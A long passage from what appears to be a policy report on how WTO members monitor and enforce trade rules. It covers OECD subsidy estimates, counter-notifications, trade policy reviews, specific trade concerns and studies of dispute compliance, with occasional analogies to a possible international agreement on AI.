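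Cheap loans take more work, because no line in the accounts is labelled "subsidy". The OECD estimates the interest rate that a commercial lender would have charged a company with similar finances, and compares it with the rate the company paid:

Support = debt × (estimated market rate − rate paid)

If a steelmaker owes US$10 billion at 3% interest when an ordinary bank would have charged 5%, it receives US$200 million a year in support without any direct payment from the government. The OECD makes a similar calculation for government shareholdings by checking whether the company earns enough to satisfy a private investor.

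In 2019 the OECD applied this approach to two industries. It estimated that 17 large aluminium companies had received up to US$70 billion of support between 2013 and 2017. Much of the support to Chinese companies came through cheap finance. It also found that 21 semiconductor companies had received more than US$50 billion between 2014 and 2018. Most of the support through shareholdings went to Chinese chipmakers, in which national and local government funds had invested heavily.

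These figures are hard to compare with what the same governments notified. A WTO subsidy report lists programmes, sometimes without amounts and usually without naming the companies that benefit. The accounts show what a company received but may not show which programme or level of government paid. The two can therefore differ by billions of dollars without showing which entry is missing.

The disagreement over chip funds is partly about definitions. China has not treated its national semiconductor fund as a subsidy it must notify. When other members asked about such funds in the subsidies committee, Chinese officials replied that the funds invest on market terms. If that were true, China would have nothing to report. The OECD's estimates suggest otherwise, but they rest on a judgement about what a private investor would have accepted, and poor returns can come from bad management or a slump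 in prices as well as from subsidies.

The method doesn't work for companies that publish no accounts. It covers large firms in a few industries, and the results appear years after the money was spent. Still, it is probably the closest thing to an independent measurement of subsidies, because auditors and investors want accurate accounts for reasons unrelated to the WTO.

### Counter-notification

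Rival governments can put what they find on the WTO's record. Under the subsidies agreement, a member can question another in writing about any subsidy, and the other must answer quickly and fully. If a member believes another government should have notified a subsidy, it first raises the matter with that government. If the government still doesn't notify the subsidy promptly, the member can report it to the committee.

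In October 2011 the United States reported nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones in this way. Much of the evidence came from laws and regulations that the two governments had published at home.

By then China had submitted one subsidy report, in 2006, covering 2001 to 2004. In the same month as the American filing, it submitted a second, which covered 2005 to 2008 and listed 93 programmes. A report of that size takes more than a few weeks to prepare, so the American filing can at most have sped up its submission. The United States later filed several more counter-notifications, bringing the total to several hundred Chinese measures.

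Neither Chinese report listed any local government subsidies. This was a large omission, since provinces and cities do most of China's public spending. The duty to notify has covered their subsidies since China joined the WTO in December 2001, but China first reported them in July 2016, more than fourteen years later.

Litigation probably did more than counter-notification to bring about China's July 2016 report of local subsidies. In February 2015 the United States started a dispute over support that Chinese authorities gave exporters in designated industrial zones, and the two governments settled it in April 2016. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative, the local subsidies China reported that July were largely the ones the United States had challenged. China was also hosting the G20's trade ministers that month, which may have given it a reason to show progress. Its next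 report, in 2018, covered every province for the first time.

The delay may have been partly administrative, because hundreds of local governments held the details. But foreign researchers were finding some of the programmes on public websites, so the difficulty of collecting information cannot explain why China reported none of them for so long. Local support remains substantial. According to Angeles and Sancho, three Chinese provincial-level governments launched investment funds worth nearly US$5 billion in total in June 2026.

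India buys rice and wheat from farmers at guaranteed prices, and WTO rules limit such support to 10% of the value of each crop. India had reported support within the limit. In May 2018 the United States filed the first counter-notification under the WTO's agriculture agreement, in which it calculated that India's support exceeded 60% of the value of production for wheat and 70% for rice.

Both governments started from much the same public data on prices and harvests. The WTO formula multiplies the gap between the guaranteed price and a fixed reference price from the 1980s by the quantity of the crop eligible for the guaranteed price. India counted only the grain it had bought, while the United States counted the whole crop. Suppose the price gap is US$100 a tonne and farmers grow 100 million tonnes, worth US$30 billion, of which the government buys 25 million. Support is US$2.5 billion, or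 8.3% of the crop's value, if only the purchases count, and US$10 billion, or 33.3%, if the whole crop counts. India also did the calculation in dollars and the United States in rupees, which widened the difference between their results because the rupee had lost much of its value since the 1980s.

India did not accept the American figures. In 2020 it reported that its rice support for the 2018–19 season was about US$5 billion on a crop worth US$43.7 billion, or roughly 11.5%, which was over the limit by its own method. It invoked a 2013 agreement that shields some public food-stock programmes from legal challenge. The new figure was only slightly closer to the American one, and higher guaranteed prices alone may explain the increase, without any influence from the counter-notification.

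Australia filed a similar report on Indian sugarcane in November 2018 and then brought a dispute, together with Brazil and Guatemala. A panel ruled against India in December 2021, but India appealed to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear the case.

A counter-notification is an accusation by an interested party, and it has no more legal authority than the report it challenges. The accused government can dispute the figures or say that a programme has ended, and the committee cannot decide who is right. The filings also reflect the accusers' commercial interests. American exporters, for example, compete with Indian rice and Chinese steel. Few governments have the staff to read another country's regulations in its own language, and members with close political or commercial ties have good reason not to embarrass each other.

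### Dependence on public evidence

All of these checks depend on evidence that somebody produced for another purpose. Legislatures need budgets, investors need accounts, and companies need to be able to find out about grants to apply for them. A foreign competitor that loses sales has a reason to collect this evidence and take it to its own government.

A government that publishes less is therefore harder to catch. Openness can even make a country look worse, as the monthly counts for the United States and China suggest. Governments can also respond to scrutiny by changing what they say in public. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with targets for domestic production, after it became a focus of American complaints in 2018. Foreign analysts lost a convenient guide to official priorities, but government support for the industries may have continued.

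Classified programmes are the hardest to monitor with outside data, because their budgets are secret and the work may take place inside government laboratories. A military training run might therefore leave almost none of the evidence that trade monitors rely on.

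## Studies of peer review: policy reviews and committee questions

Outside evidence about a government's trade measures has little effect until someone raises it with that government. WTO members can do this without litigation, either in a trade policy review or in the committees that oversee each agreement. Researchers have tallied who takes part in the reviews and what they ask. For the committees, the Secretariat counts how many complaints members later report as resolved.

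### How a trade policy review runs

Before the review meeting, all members receive a report from the government under review and another from the Secretariat. The Secretariat bases its report largely on information from that government. As Karlas and Parízek (2018) explain in *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, delegations compare the reports with what they know from other sources, such as their own companies, and send in written questions.

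The meeting in Geneva is held on two days, usually with a day in between. The Gambia's review, for example, took place on 4 and 6 February 2026, according to the list of American statements in USTR's *WTO Remarks and Mentions*. A discussant, normally a diplomat from another member, opens the debate with comments on the reports. Delegations then make statements and can ask more questions, and the government under review replies. The minutes, questions and answers become public about six weeks later, according to the WTO's *Trade Policy Reviews* page.

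Reviews of large traders generate a lot of paperwork. The European Union received over 1,600 questions from 39 members in 2020, according to the European Commission's *WTO Members assess EU's track record on trade policy* (2020).

Until 2018 the four largest traders (the United States, the European Union, China and Japan) had a review every two years, the next 16 every four years and all other members every six. The Secretariat struggled to keep up with this timetable, and since 2019 the intervals have been three, five and seven years. *Changing the TPRM*, an essay on the new timetable, argues that it solves this problem but could harm developing countries, which have the fewest other ways to learn about their trading partners' policies. Even three years would be a long interval for AI, since developers could release several generations of systems between reviews.

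### Why governments accepted the reviews

The ban on using reviews for enforcement or in disputes makes them look weak, but it helped governments agree to them.

Ghosh (2008) traces the negotiations in *Information Gaps, Information Systems, and the WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, the working paper behind his 2010 article, *Developing countries in the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism*. In 1985 an expert group led by Fritz Leutwiler, a Swiss central banker, proposed regular oversight of every country's trade policies, with the GATT's staff acting "as watchdog (though not judge)". Rich countries liked the idea because it would give early warning of new barriers and help governments resist domestic lobbies.

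Developing countries wanted the large traders scrutinized. Some developing countries already had to explain their policies to the GATT when they joined or when they restricted imports to save foreign currency, while nobody regularly examined the major powers. The only available survey of trade barriers worldwide came from the US Trade Representative, and it left out American barriers. But developing countries also feared that rich governments would use the reviews to push them to change their policies. India, writing for the group, said the reviews should not lead to binding conclusions or start a legal process, and Jamaica wanted no new obligations.

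Governments also expected benefits at home. Officials told Ghosh that a good review could reassure investors, and that preparing for one made ministries talk to each other. An Australian delegate said that reviews let the WTO's staff make a case for reform that domestic reformers could not make themselves.

Some governments saw the weakness in this bargain at the time. Canada asked what would happen after a review and how the reviews would relate to dispute settlement, but the negotiators never settled how a review would lead to a change in policy. Rival governments might accept an AI review on similar terms, since neither would be giving the other evidence for a court case, but they would also face the question of what happens after a review.

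### Who takes part, and what they ask

Ghosh examined 174 trade policy reviews held between 1995 and mid-2007. The four largest traders almost always took part, but few of the next sixteen spoke or asked questions in more than half of the meetings. The average least developed member took part in three. Many of these countries had no permanent office in Geneva, and those that did often had to choose between a review and a meeting that mattered more to them.

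Participation later rose. Karlas and Parízek collected all the statements and written questions from the 95 reviews held between 2009 and 2014. Of 125 members, counting the European Union as one, 101 took part directly at least once and only six took no part. China, Brazil and India, which had missed many reviews in Ghosh's period, rarely missed one in these years.

A few members still accounted for a disproportionate share of the activity. Karlas and Parízek built an index that gives equal weight to the number and length of a member's statements and of its written questions. The European Union accounted for 7.7% of all activity and the United States for 7.3%, compared with an average of 0.8% per member. Six members wrote nearly half of the text of the written questions but delivered only about a third of the text of the statements. A useful written question takes more preparation than a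 polite general statement because someone has to study the other country's rules.

Economic size and the number of international organisations a member belonged to explained about 60% of the differences in activity between members. Members with a 10% larger economy were about 5% more active, as were those that belonged to one more international organisation. Once the researchers allowed for these and other factors, the size of a country's mission in Geneva made no difference. That is a little surprising because governments often blame a shortage of staff, but large economies also tend to have large missions, so the two effects are hard to separate.

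A WTO member's main trading partners usually attend its trade policy review. In *The Process Performance of the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (2019), Karlas and Parízek found that, in the most recent period they studied, the participants in an average review supplied up to 95% of the reviewed member's imports. The reviews also included substantial criticism, especially of farm policy. Karlas and Parízek mainly criticized the format, which they considered too formal, with little real discussion.

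Ghosh also tested whether the reviews dealt with the measures that members cared about most. He took 172 pairs of complainants and defendants from WTO disputes and checked whether the disputed measure had come up in the defendant's reviews before and after the complaint. The complainants were all developing, newly industrialised or formerly communist economies.

| | Review before the dispute | Review after the dispute began |
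|---|---|---|
| The Secretariat's report mentioned the measure | 53% | 80% |
| The complainant sent advance questions about it | About 25% | Under 20% |
| Other members sent advance questions about it | 60% | 55% |

The Secretariat's staff identified more than half of the measures before anyone had filed a case. That is a respectable result for a small team, although many of the later mentions were only footnotes. It is less clear why the complainants stayed silent in the reviews. Ghosh concludes that members did not see the reviews as an effective place to apply pressure. A government preparing a case may also prefer not to reveal its arguments, particularly as it cannot use the review in the dispute.

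Researchers disagree about how critical the Secretariat's reports are. *The Trade Policy Review Mechanism at 30* (2019) summarises a book that compared them with the governments' own reports. If large members could influence the staff, the Secretariat's reports on them should have matched the governments' reports more closely than its reports on small members did. The book found no favouritism towards large members. Zahrnt's *The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, written during the financial crisis, criticised the Secretariat's reports as superficial and uncritical. Both could be right, because the reports can be equally mild about all members.

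The Secretariat's resources also limit what it can find. When Ghosh was writing, at most two staff members spent eight or nine months on a report, whereas the International Monetary Fund had about ten people spend a year on a country like the United States. The Secretariat also made little use of unofficial data. Members told him they wanted more analysis, but they were wary of giving the staff the authority to investigate further.

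These studies measure attendance, the volume of questions and whether a topic came up, but not how often a government changed a policy because of its review. Ghosh heard of reviews that had improved coordination between ministries, but he found no systematic procedure for checking whether governments had acted on the criticism.

### Recent reviews of the United States and China

China's last two reviews took place in October 2021 and July 2024, roughly on the three-year schedule. In both, the United States criticised Chinese subsidies and state control of the economy, and China rejected the criticism.

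The United States' trade policy review is about a year late. Its last review was in December 2022, and the next is scheduled for 16–18 December 2026, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO: US trade policy review set for December amid key reform debates*. Kanth suggests that the change of administration may explain the delay, but the new administration had been in office for almost a year when the three-year interval ran out. Meanwhile, the United States raised its own tariffs but kept questioning other members, and it spoke at the reviews of The Gambia, Papua New Guinea and Belize in the first half of 2026.

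At the 2022 review, most members complained that the United States was blocking the WTO's appeal court and hoped for a working dispute system by 2024. Diplomats told Kanth that at the coming review they wanted to ask when the United States would notify its recent trade deals and how it would compensate members for the harm it had done. One envoy feared that governments under American pressure would offer nothing but "niceties".

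A large member faces few consequences for postponing its review. The delay matters most when policy is changing quickly, because other governments need answers then. An AI agreement could prevent postponement by setting a date that the government under review could not change, though that government could still refuse to attend.

### Specific trade concerns

Members can question another member's measure without waiting for a review or starting litigation by raising a complaint, called a specific trade concern, in a WTO committee. Often a company has spotted the problem and told its government. The government puts the matter on the committee's agenda, explains its objection, and hears the other side's reply. Other members can join in. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the complainant can raise the concern again at the next meeting.

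Many concerns are about drafts or new rules that officials can still change fairly easily. In late 2014, for example, China's banking regulator told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" computer technology, with a target of 75% by 2019. Suppliers would have had to give the authorities their source code, among other conditions. Foreign technology companies objected, and in March 2015 the United States, the European Union and others raised the rules in the committee on product standards. In April the Chinese authorities suspended the rules to revise them.

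The committee deserves only part of the credit, because foreign business groups and senior American officials were also pressing China directly. Some of the same ideas returned in China's 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which other members raised as a new concern. Whether the first concern was settled or continued as the new one is a matter of judgement.

WTO members discussed 79 concerns in the committee on product standards in November 2026, according to *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (WTO, 2026). The food safety committee dealt with 78 issues the same month, most of which had been raised before, according to Whitworth's *Countries try to solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (2026). The Goods Council, which supervises the committees on trade in goods, considered another 38, only five of them new.

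### How many concerns members settle

According to Freight News, the Secretariat told the Goods Council in May 2026 that members had reported 108 concerns as resolved or partially resolved, about half of those it counted. An updated report in November put the share at 35% of the 241 concerns raised in the Council between 1995 and May 2026, or about 84 concerns, according to the WTO. The earlier 108 would be 45% of the same 241, so the Secretariat may have reclassified some concerns or used a different list in May. The November figure is safer to use because the WTO gives the total it is based on.

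According to the WTO Director-General's 2019 monitoring report, 43% of the food safety and animal and plant health concerns raised since 1995 had been resolved or partially resolved. The report also counted about 230 concerns in the year to October 2019 in bodies other than the food safety and product standards committees. Over the same period, 29 new dispute panels started work. Most concerns evidently do not lead to litigation, but many are not settled either. Members often raise the same concern at meeting after meeting, sometimes in several committees at once.

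All these percentages depend on members telling the Secretariat that a problem is over. An exporter may not tell its government that a problem has gone away, and the government may not tell the WTO, so the true share of resolved problems could be higher. "Partially resolved" can cover anything from a nearly complete solution to a minor concession.

A measure can also end for reasons unrelated to the committee. In 2026 the Committee on Balance of Payments held consultations, a separate procedure from specific trade concerns, on a 10% US import surcharge. The committee closed the consultations in October because the surcharge had ended on 24 July, according to the WTO's *WTO members conclude review of US import surcharges following removal of measure* (2026). American law limits a balance-of-payments surcharge to 150 days unless Congress extends it, so the measure might well have ended on that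 date even without discussion in Geneva.

A better test would compare measures that members raised in a committee with similar measures that nobody raised, and check how often governments changed the measures in each group. The test would still be imperfect, because governments probably raise the concerns they care about most, which may be the hardest to settle.

### Questions without answers

Members ask each other many questions about both notifications and new rules. The agriculture committee handled 229 questions at its May 2026 meeting, according to SUFE's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support* (2026). The chair reminded members to reply because several answers were still outstanding.

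The United States complained in the Goods Council that same month that many written questions in WTO committees had gone unanswered for years. It said the problem was the absence of replies rather than their quality. Another member pointed out that the United States, the European Union and several others had also failed to respond. A shortage of staff is unlikely to be the main reason for these governments' missing replies, as with their missing notifications.

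Answers do not always help much either. India's support for rice and wheat farmers came up again in the agriculture committee in May 2026, when the United States, Australia, Paraguay and Ukraine filed a counter-notification. India replied that their findings rested on disputed data. The two sides still disagree about the figures eight years after the first American filing on the same crops.

The agriculture committee puts every question and reply into a database, so the share of questions answered would be fairly easy to calculate. An AI agreement could also set a deadline for each reply and publish a list of overdue ones. A government could still send an empty answer, but other governments could then point to it.

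### The case for quiet work

Some people who know the WTO well think this routine questioning is the most useful thing it does. Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told the committee on product standards in November 2026 that much of the WTO's value comes from its "quiet, regular, nuts-and-bolts work". She has an interest in saying so, but Wolfe, a trade scholar who is critical of the WTO, makes a similar argument.

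Wolfe thinks that the WTO performs none of its main tasks very well. With negotiations blocked and the dispute system under strain, he would put more emphasis on its work in collecting trade policy information and giving governments a place to discuss it. He argues that governments do not have fixed views on every problem. By questioning each other over several years, officials may come to agree on what is causing a problem, and only then can they work out a rule they would all accept.

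He gives fisheries subsidies as an example. After ministers failed to reach a deal in 2017, the United States suggested that members stop repeating their positions and ask the Secretariat and other organisations for better information on illegal fishing and depleted stocks. Members later concluded the fisheries agreement, although it is hard to know how much of a role better information played.

The argument is plausible for product standards and food safety, where both sides usually want trade to continue and a small change in the text may be enough. It is weaker for subsidies to strategic industries, where the government understands the objection and has decided to carry on. Limits on AI chips would probably run into the same difficulty, but patient technical discussion might help with questions about how each country tests its AI systems.

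Wolfe also suggests a way to find out whether a committee is useful. At the OECD, each committee's mandate expires periodically, and a small evaluation unit checks the committee's work before member countries renew the mandate. The evaluators ask officials in national capitals how useful the work has been and look for effects on policy, such as a government proposing to turn a recommendation into law. Wolfe does not want outsiders to evaluate the WTO in this way, and would instead have the members of each committee ask themselves whether their information is good enough.

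## Statistical studies of disputes: who complies, and how fast

When questions in a committee do not settle a complaint, a member can ask for a panel. Defendants lose about 90% of the cases that reach a ruling, according to *Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022). It is harder to establish whether the loser then changes the offending measure. Published compliance rates range from under 50% to over 90%. The studies cover many of the same disputes, but the researchers defined compliance differently.

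### What each study counted

Davey's *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2009) gives a compliance rate of 83% for the WTO's first ten years. The figure comes from his earlier study, *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2005), which covered 58 disputes, with ten problem cases outstanding. Governments that acted long after their deadlines could still count towards the 83%. The rate was about 60% when Davey counted only action within the compliance period.

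Some of that action also made little difference. In disputes over anti-dumping and similar duties, the losing government usually modified the measure instead of withdrawing it, and about half the time the duty barely changed.

Reich treated the loser of a dispute as compliant if the winner never asked for permission to retaliate, on the assumption that a dissatisfied winner would ask. This meant he didn't have to judge whether a new measure was good enough. Between 1995 and 2015, winners asked to retaliate in 27 of the 141 disputes with at least one violation, which gives a compliance rate of about 81%.

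Reich's method is easy to repeat, but a winner may have reasons other than compliance for not asking to retaliate. In 2002 the European Union won a dispute over an American intellectual property law. Seven years later Congress had still not changed the law and the EU had not asked to retaliate, which Davey suggests may have been because little trade was at stake. Reich's method records that dispute as a success. It can also record compliance as non-compliance, as in the dispute over meat labels, where Canada and Mexico asked to retaliate before Congress repealed the rule. Reich thought the two kinds of error might cancel out, but he did not test this.

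Kucik and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the losing government to change its policy before the deadline. They adapted a database that Peritz describes in *Book and WTO Dispute Data*, which uses government records, press releases and industry publications to establish whether, when and how each losing government changed its policy. The text of their article gives 75 of 158 adverse rulings between 1995 and 2015 (48%) as the number after which governments met the deadline, but their table of results by member gives 72 (46%). The text and the table also differ on Canada (64% and 54.5%), and they do not explain either difference.

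This result depends heavily on the deadline. Kucik and colleagues could measure the length of the delay in 111 of the 158 cases, those in which the government eventually complied. That implies an eventual compliance rate of about 70%, much closer to the figures of Davey and Reich. The test also leaves out solutions without a policy change, such as a deal in which the loser keeps its measure and offers the winner something else.

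Vidigal gives the highest estimate, that the parties resolved over 90% of disputes satisfactorily, through compliance or a settlement. He infers this because fewer than a tenth of the original panel reports had led to arbitration over retaliation by the end of 2019. But some of the panel reports cleared the defendant, and some winning complainants may have given up.

| Study | Period | What counted as compliance | Rate |
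|---|---|---|---|
| Vidigal | 1995–2019 | The dispute did not reach arbitration over retaliation | Over 90% |
| Davey | First ten years | The loser acted, on time or late | 83% |
| Reich | 1995–2015 | The winner did not ask to retaliate | About 80% |
| Kucik and colleagues | 1995–2015 | The loser changed its policy, on time or late | About 70% (implied) |
| Davey | First ten years | The loser acted within the compliance period | About 60% |
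| Kucik and colleagues | 1995–2015 | The loser changed its policy by the deadline | 46–48% |

The WTO lawyer Valerie Hughes, whom Taylor (2017) quotes in *Beyond Retaliation*, put the compliance rate between 85% and 95%, "depending on when and how you count non-compliance". For most trade measures, late compliance costs exporters money but still solves the problem. An agreement on AI would more often need to count late compliance as non-compliance, because a developer that missed the deadline for stopping an illegal training run by a year would probably have finished the run by then.

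### Which members comply on time

On-time compliance varies widely between members. These are the figures from the table by Kucik and colleagues for some of the most frequent defendants:

| Member | Adverse rulings | Complied on time | Rate | Average days to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 26 | 45% | 527 |
| European Union | 28 | 7 | 25% | 379 |
| Canada | 11 | 6 | 55% | 739 |
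| China | 10 | 7 | 70% | 314 |
| South Korea | 7 | 6 | 86% | 239 |
| Japan | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1,171 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 100% | 314 |

The last column covers only the cases in which the government eventually complied, so the European Union can have a worse on-time record than the United States but a shorter average delay. Most of the case counts are also too small to support firm conclusions. If one more of South Korea's cases had been late, its on-time rate would have been 71% instead of 86%.

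By Reich's measure, the United States looks considerably worse than the others. It was the target of 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate up to 2015, while the EU was the target of six. Of the 75 complainants that won against the United States, about a third asked to retaliate. But eight of the 26 requests concerned a single law, the Byrd Amendment of 2000, which paid the proceeds of anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties.

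China's record looks perfect by Reich's measure because no government had asked to retaliate against it by 2015, but Kucik and colleagues found that it missed three out of ten deadlines. Reich noted that other governments had begun to dispute whether China had complied, and he wondered whether it was learning delaying tactics from the United States, the EU and Canada.

Poorer countries generally comply sooner. Davey found an on-time rate of over 80% for developing countries and 50% for the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia, the developed countries that had missed deadlines. Of the 52 complainants that Reich counted as having won against developing countries, only one asked to retaliate. Poorer countries may comply sooner because they have more to lose from a quarrel with a large trading partner. Kucik and colleagues found that a defendant was less likely to comply on time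 the larger its economy was relative to the complainant's. They estimated that a defendant with three-quarters of the two sides' combined output was about 22 percentage points less likely to meet the deadline than one with a quarter. The type of dispute matters too. Davey notes that the rich countries often missed deadlines in cases against each other, and many of those cases concerned farm support or food safety.

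Reich counted 36 reports by compliance panels between 1995 and 2016, and only three found full compliance. In another three or four cases the government had largely complied. The winning side requested retaliation in 21 of the 33 disputes in which the panel found a shortfall. Reich concludes that many of the governments that fell short had no real doubt about what the ruling required and were deliberately delaying.

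The 21 requests support him better than the 33 findings do. Defendants also lose about 90% of ordinary cases, because complainants tend to bring cases they expect to win. A similar loss rate before compliance panels therefore does not prove bad faith. But a government that keeps its measure after losing twice can hardly claim to have misunderstood the rulings.

### How long it takes

Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, measured each stage of the procedure up to mid-2020 and found that nearly every stage took longer than the rules allow.

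| Stage | Limit or guideline | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations, until members set up a panel | 2 months | 5.4 months |
| Panel | 9 months | 17.1 months |
| Appeal | 2–3 months | 4.3 months |
| Compliance period, if the two sides agree on it | None | 9.7 months |
| Compliance period, if an arbitrator sets it | 15 months | 11.5 months |
| Compliance panel | 3 months | 13.2 months |
| Appeal from a compliance panel | 2–3 months | 5.4 months |

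A complainant that goes through every stage up to the end of the compliance period waits about three years. If it then has to go to a compliance panel and defend the result on appeal, it waits roughly another year and a half. These totals are approximate because fewer disputes reach the later stages.

According to Hoekman and colleagues, winners of disputes regularly propose unrealistically short compliance periods and losers propose long ones, and arbitrators tend to split the difference. This gives both sides reason to exaggerate.

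Kucik and colleagues found that governments had an average of 335 days between the appeal report and the deadline. Those that complied took about 485 days on average, with a standard deviation of 586 days, so a few very slow cases must account for much of the delay. The true delay is longer, because the calculation leaves out governments that never complied.

A government owes nothing for past harm if it complies by the deadline, and the industry it protects benefits until then, so the government has a reason to be slow. Reich adds that a government known for using every available delay also raises the cost of suing it. Other members may then settle for half of what they are entitled to, or not complain at all.

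The effect is clearest for safeguards, which are temporary restrictions to protect an industry from a sudden rise in imports. Davey found that losing governments usually withdrew them on time, but by then the restrictions had often lasted for most or all of the period the government had planned. These cases still count as successes in compliance statistics.

The EU's rules on banana imports favoured fruit from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries over fruit from Latin America, and they also benefited European distributors. Latin American exporters and the United States won before a panel and on appeal in 1997, after earlier challenges under the GATT. The EU did not finally change the system until 2011, and Ecuador, one of the winners, never received compensation for the trade it lost.

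Davey proposes three changes to make delay less attractive. Winners could choose regular monetary payments instead of retaliation. The amount owed would be calculated from a date before the deadline, so a late government would also pay for some of the earlier harm. Finally, the penalty would grow over time. He accepts that rich countries might treat payments as the price of breaking the rules, and suggests tying the amount to the size of the offender's economy. He doubts that even these changes would be enough for safeguards and anti-dumping duties, since a government that removed its measure by the deadline would still pay nothing.

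Many regional trade agreements have shortened the process instead. Vidigal reports that most of them set much shorter compliance periods than the WTO's. Many also let the winner retaliate as soon as the period ends, and the loser must then show that the retaliation is excessive. There is little evidence on whether this works better, because governments took almost all their disputes to the WTO until 2019.

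### What authorised retaliation has achieved

By June 2022 the WTO had authorised retaliation in 16 disputes. Eleven were against the United States and three against the EU. The other two came from the dispute between Brazil and Canada over subsidies to aircraft makers. The fixed amounts ranged from 11.3 million Canadian dollars a year for Canada, over the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, to almost US$7.5 billion a year for the United States, over European aircraft subsidies.

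Most winners did not use the permission. Vidigal writes that they left it unused in more than 70% of the disputes, but his own table marks six of the 16 as used, which leaves 10, or 63%. His account of what happened afterwards gives a mixed picture:

| What followed | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The loser changed its measure before the winner retaliated | US meat labels, US tuna labels, US anti-dumping law of 1916 |
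| The loser changed its measure after retaliation | US tax break for exporters, Byrd Amendment, EU banana rules |
| The two sides settled without compliance | US cotton subsidies, EU ban on hormone-treated beef |
| The loser changed part of its measure | US duties on washing machines |
| The loser changed nothing | US restrictions on online gambling |
| Both sides won the right to retaliate | Brazil–Canada aircraft subsidies (neither did), US–EU aircraft subsidies (both did) |
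| Permission came during a wider tariff war | Two Chinese cases against the United States |

The dispute over the US tax break for exporters best shows how retaliation works. American law allowed exporters to pay less tax on income they earned through "foreign sales corporations". The EU complained that this was an export subsidy, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States in February 2000. Congress passed a replacement, which the EU also challenged successfully. In August 2002 the arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate by just over US$4 billion a year, by far the largest sum until then.

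The EU waited until March 2004, then put an extra duty of 5% on a long list of American products and raised it by one percentage point every month. The rising duty kept the dispute in the news, and each increase gave Congress a fresh reason to act before the next. Some members of Congress cited the increases when they called for a change in the law. Congress repealed the tax break in October 2004, when the duty had reached 12%, and in 2006 it cut back benefits that it had left in place for some companies.

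The duties probably helped, but they may not have been decisive. As late as July 2004, the trade press was reporting that they had not created the expected pressure. Even in this relatively successful case, American exporters kept the tax break for more than four years after the ruling. The EU was also able to wait, and it bought enough American goods for its duties to matter.

Antigua won a dispute over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by US$21 million a year. Taylor, who studied the eleven disputes that had reached this stage by 2017, lists the case as unresolved because Antigua was in no position to retaliate. A small island that raises tariffs on American goods mostly makes its own imports more expensive. Davey found that no small or developing country had ever retaliated, except arguably Mexico, which acted against the Byrd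 Amendment only after the EU and Canada had done so.

Retaliation does not always make a large economy comply either. The United States and Canada raised duties on European goods in 1999 because of the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. The ban was still in force almost nine years later, and the parties eventually settled without lifting it. Taylor groups the banana dispute with this one, whereas Vidigal says the winners of that dispute accepted the EU's changes as compliance. If a winner accepts less than the rules require just to end a dispute, counting its acceptance as compliance overstates how well the losing side complied.

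A credible threat of retaliation can work faster than the formal procedure. In December 2003 the United States lifted emergency tariffs on steel soon after losing the case, with European retaliation imminent. Davey thinks the threat played a major part. But he attributes the WTO's good record mainly to its most active members regularly being both complainants and defendants, which gives them an interest in a system that works. He would keep retaliation for cases where that interest is not enough.

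The 2020 "Phase One" trade agreement between the United States and China has no tribunal. A complaint goes to increasingly senior officials, and if they cannot settle it, the complaining government may retaliate on its own judgement.

### Other governments and domestic opposition

Members with an interest in a dispute can join it as third parties and argue for either side. Kucik and colleagues found no sign that losers feel more pressure to comply when there are more third parties. In their main analysis, the number of third parties had no statistically reliable effect on whether the loser met its deadline. In another, which followed disputes over time, losers complied more slowly when there were more third parties. The likely explanation is that controversial measures attract more third parties, so the number reflects the difficulty of the case as well as the pressure on the loser.

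Domestic obstacles had clearer effects. Defendants were about 26 percentage points less likely to meet the deadline in anti-dumping cases than in other cases. Among governments that did comply, those that had to change a law took roughly two and a half times as long as those whose officials could change the measure themselves. The number of companies with a stake in the case made no measurable difference. Kucik and colleagues also found that governments complied less often when the Appellate Body had extended its earlier rulings to new questions. Together, all these factors explained only about 16% of the variation in on-time compliance.

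In her book on the WTO and the EU's Court of Justice, Peritz similarly concludes that governments are less likely to comply when the industry that benefits from the measure has the domestic political power to block reform. An industry can have that power without being large. Spilker (2012), in *Compliance with WTO Dispute Rulings*, gives the example of European opposition to genetically modified crops, in which farmers, consumer groups and environmentalists allied over a fairly small amount of trade.

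Spilker's working paper analysed 96 rulings and measured the time until the complainant officially acknowledged compliance. Governments complied fastest in disputes about tariffs or quotas on manufactured goods. They were much slower when the measure was complicated, such as a subsidy or a technical standard, and also when it protected farmers. The sample is small and the combined effect of the two factors was not what she had predicted. The slower pace for complicated measures is still plausible, because officials can change a tariff by editing a number, while they have to rewrite a safety regulation and the complainant may then argue that the new one is no better.

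A ruling can also make reform easier at home. Davis (2016), in *Deterring Disputes*, argues that political leaders can tell a domestic industry they are obeying international law, when the same concession in a private negotiation would have looked like weakness. Repeal of the Byrd Amendment seems to fit this account in part. The EU, Canada, Mexico and Japan had all retaliated by August 2005, and a month later American government auditors reported that five companies had received almost half of the money paid out under the law. Congress repealed it early the following year. The retaliation and the audit probably both weakened support for the law, and the compliance statistics cannot separate their effects.

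### Which breaches reach a ruling

Compliance rates cover only cases that end in a ruling, and most breaches never get that far. Kucik and colleagues count over 12,000 protectionist policies worldwide between 2009 and 2020 but only 220 WTO disputes, fewer than one for every 50 policies. Many of the policies were probably legal, so this ratio does not show how often breaches go unchallenged. But an 80% compliance rate among litigated cases clearly does not mean that governments obey 80% of all trade rules.

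More cases drop out between the complaint and a ruling. Kucik and colleagues say that about half of all disputes end in a formal ruling, although their sample has 175 rulings for 415 disputes, or 42%. Defendants won 17 of the 175, which leaves 158 adverse rulings in the analysis. Compliance after a ruling will look worse than the system's overall record if the easy disputes settle early, and better if complainants avoid cases in which they expect the loser to ignore the ruling.

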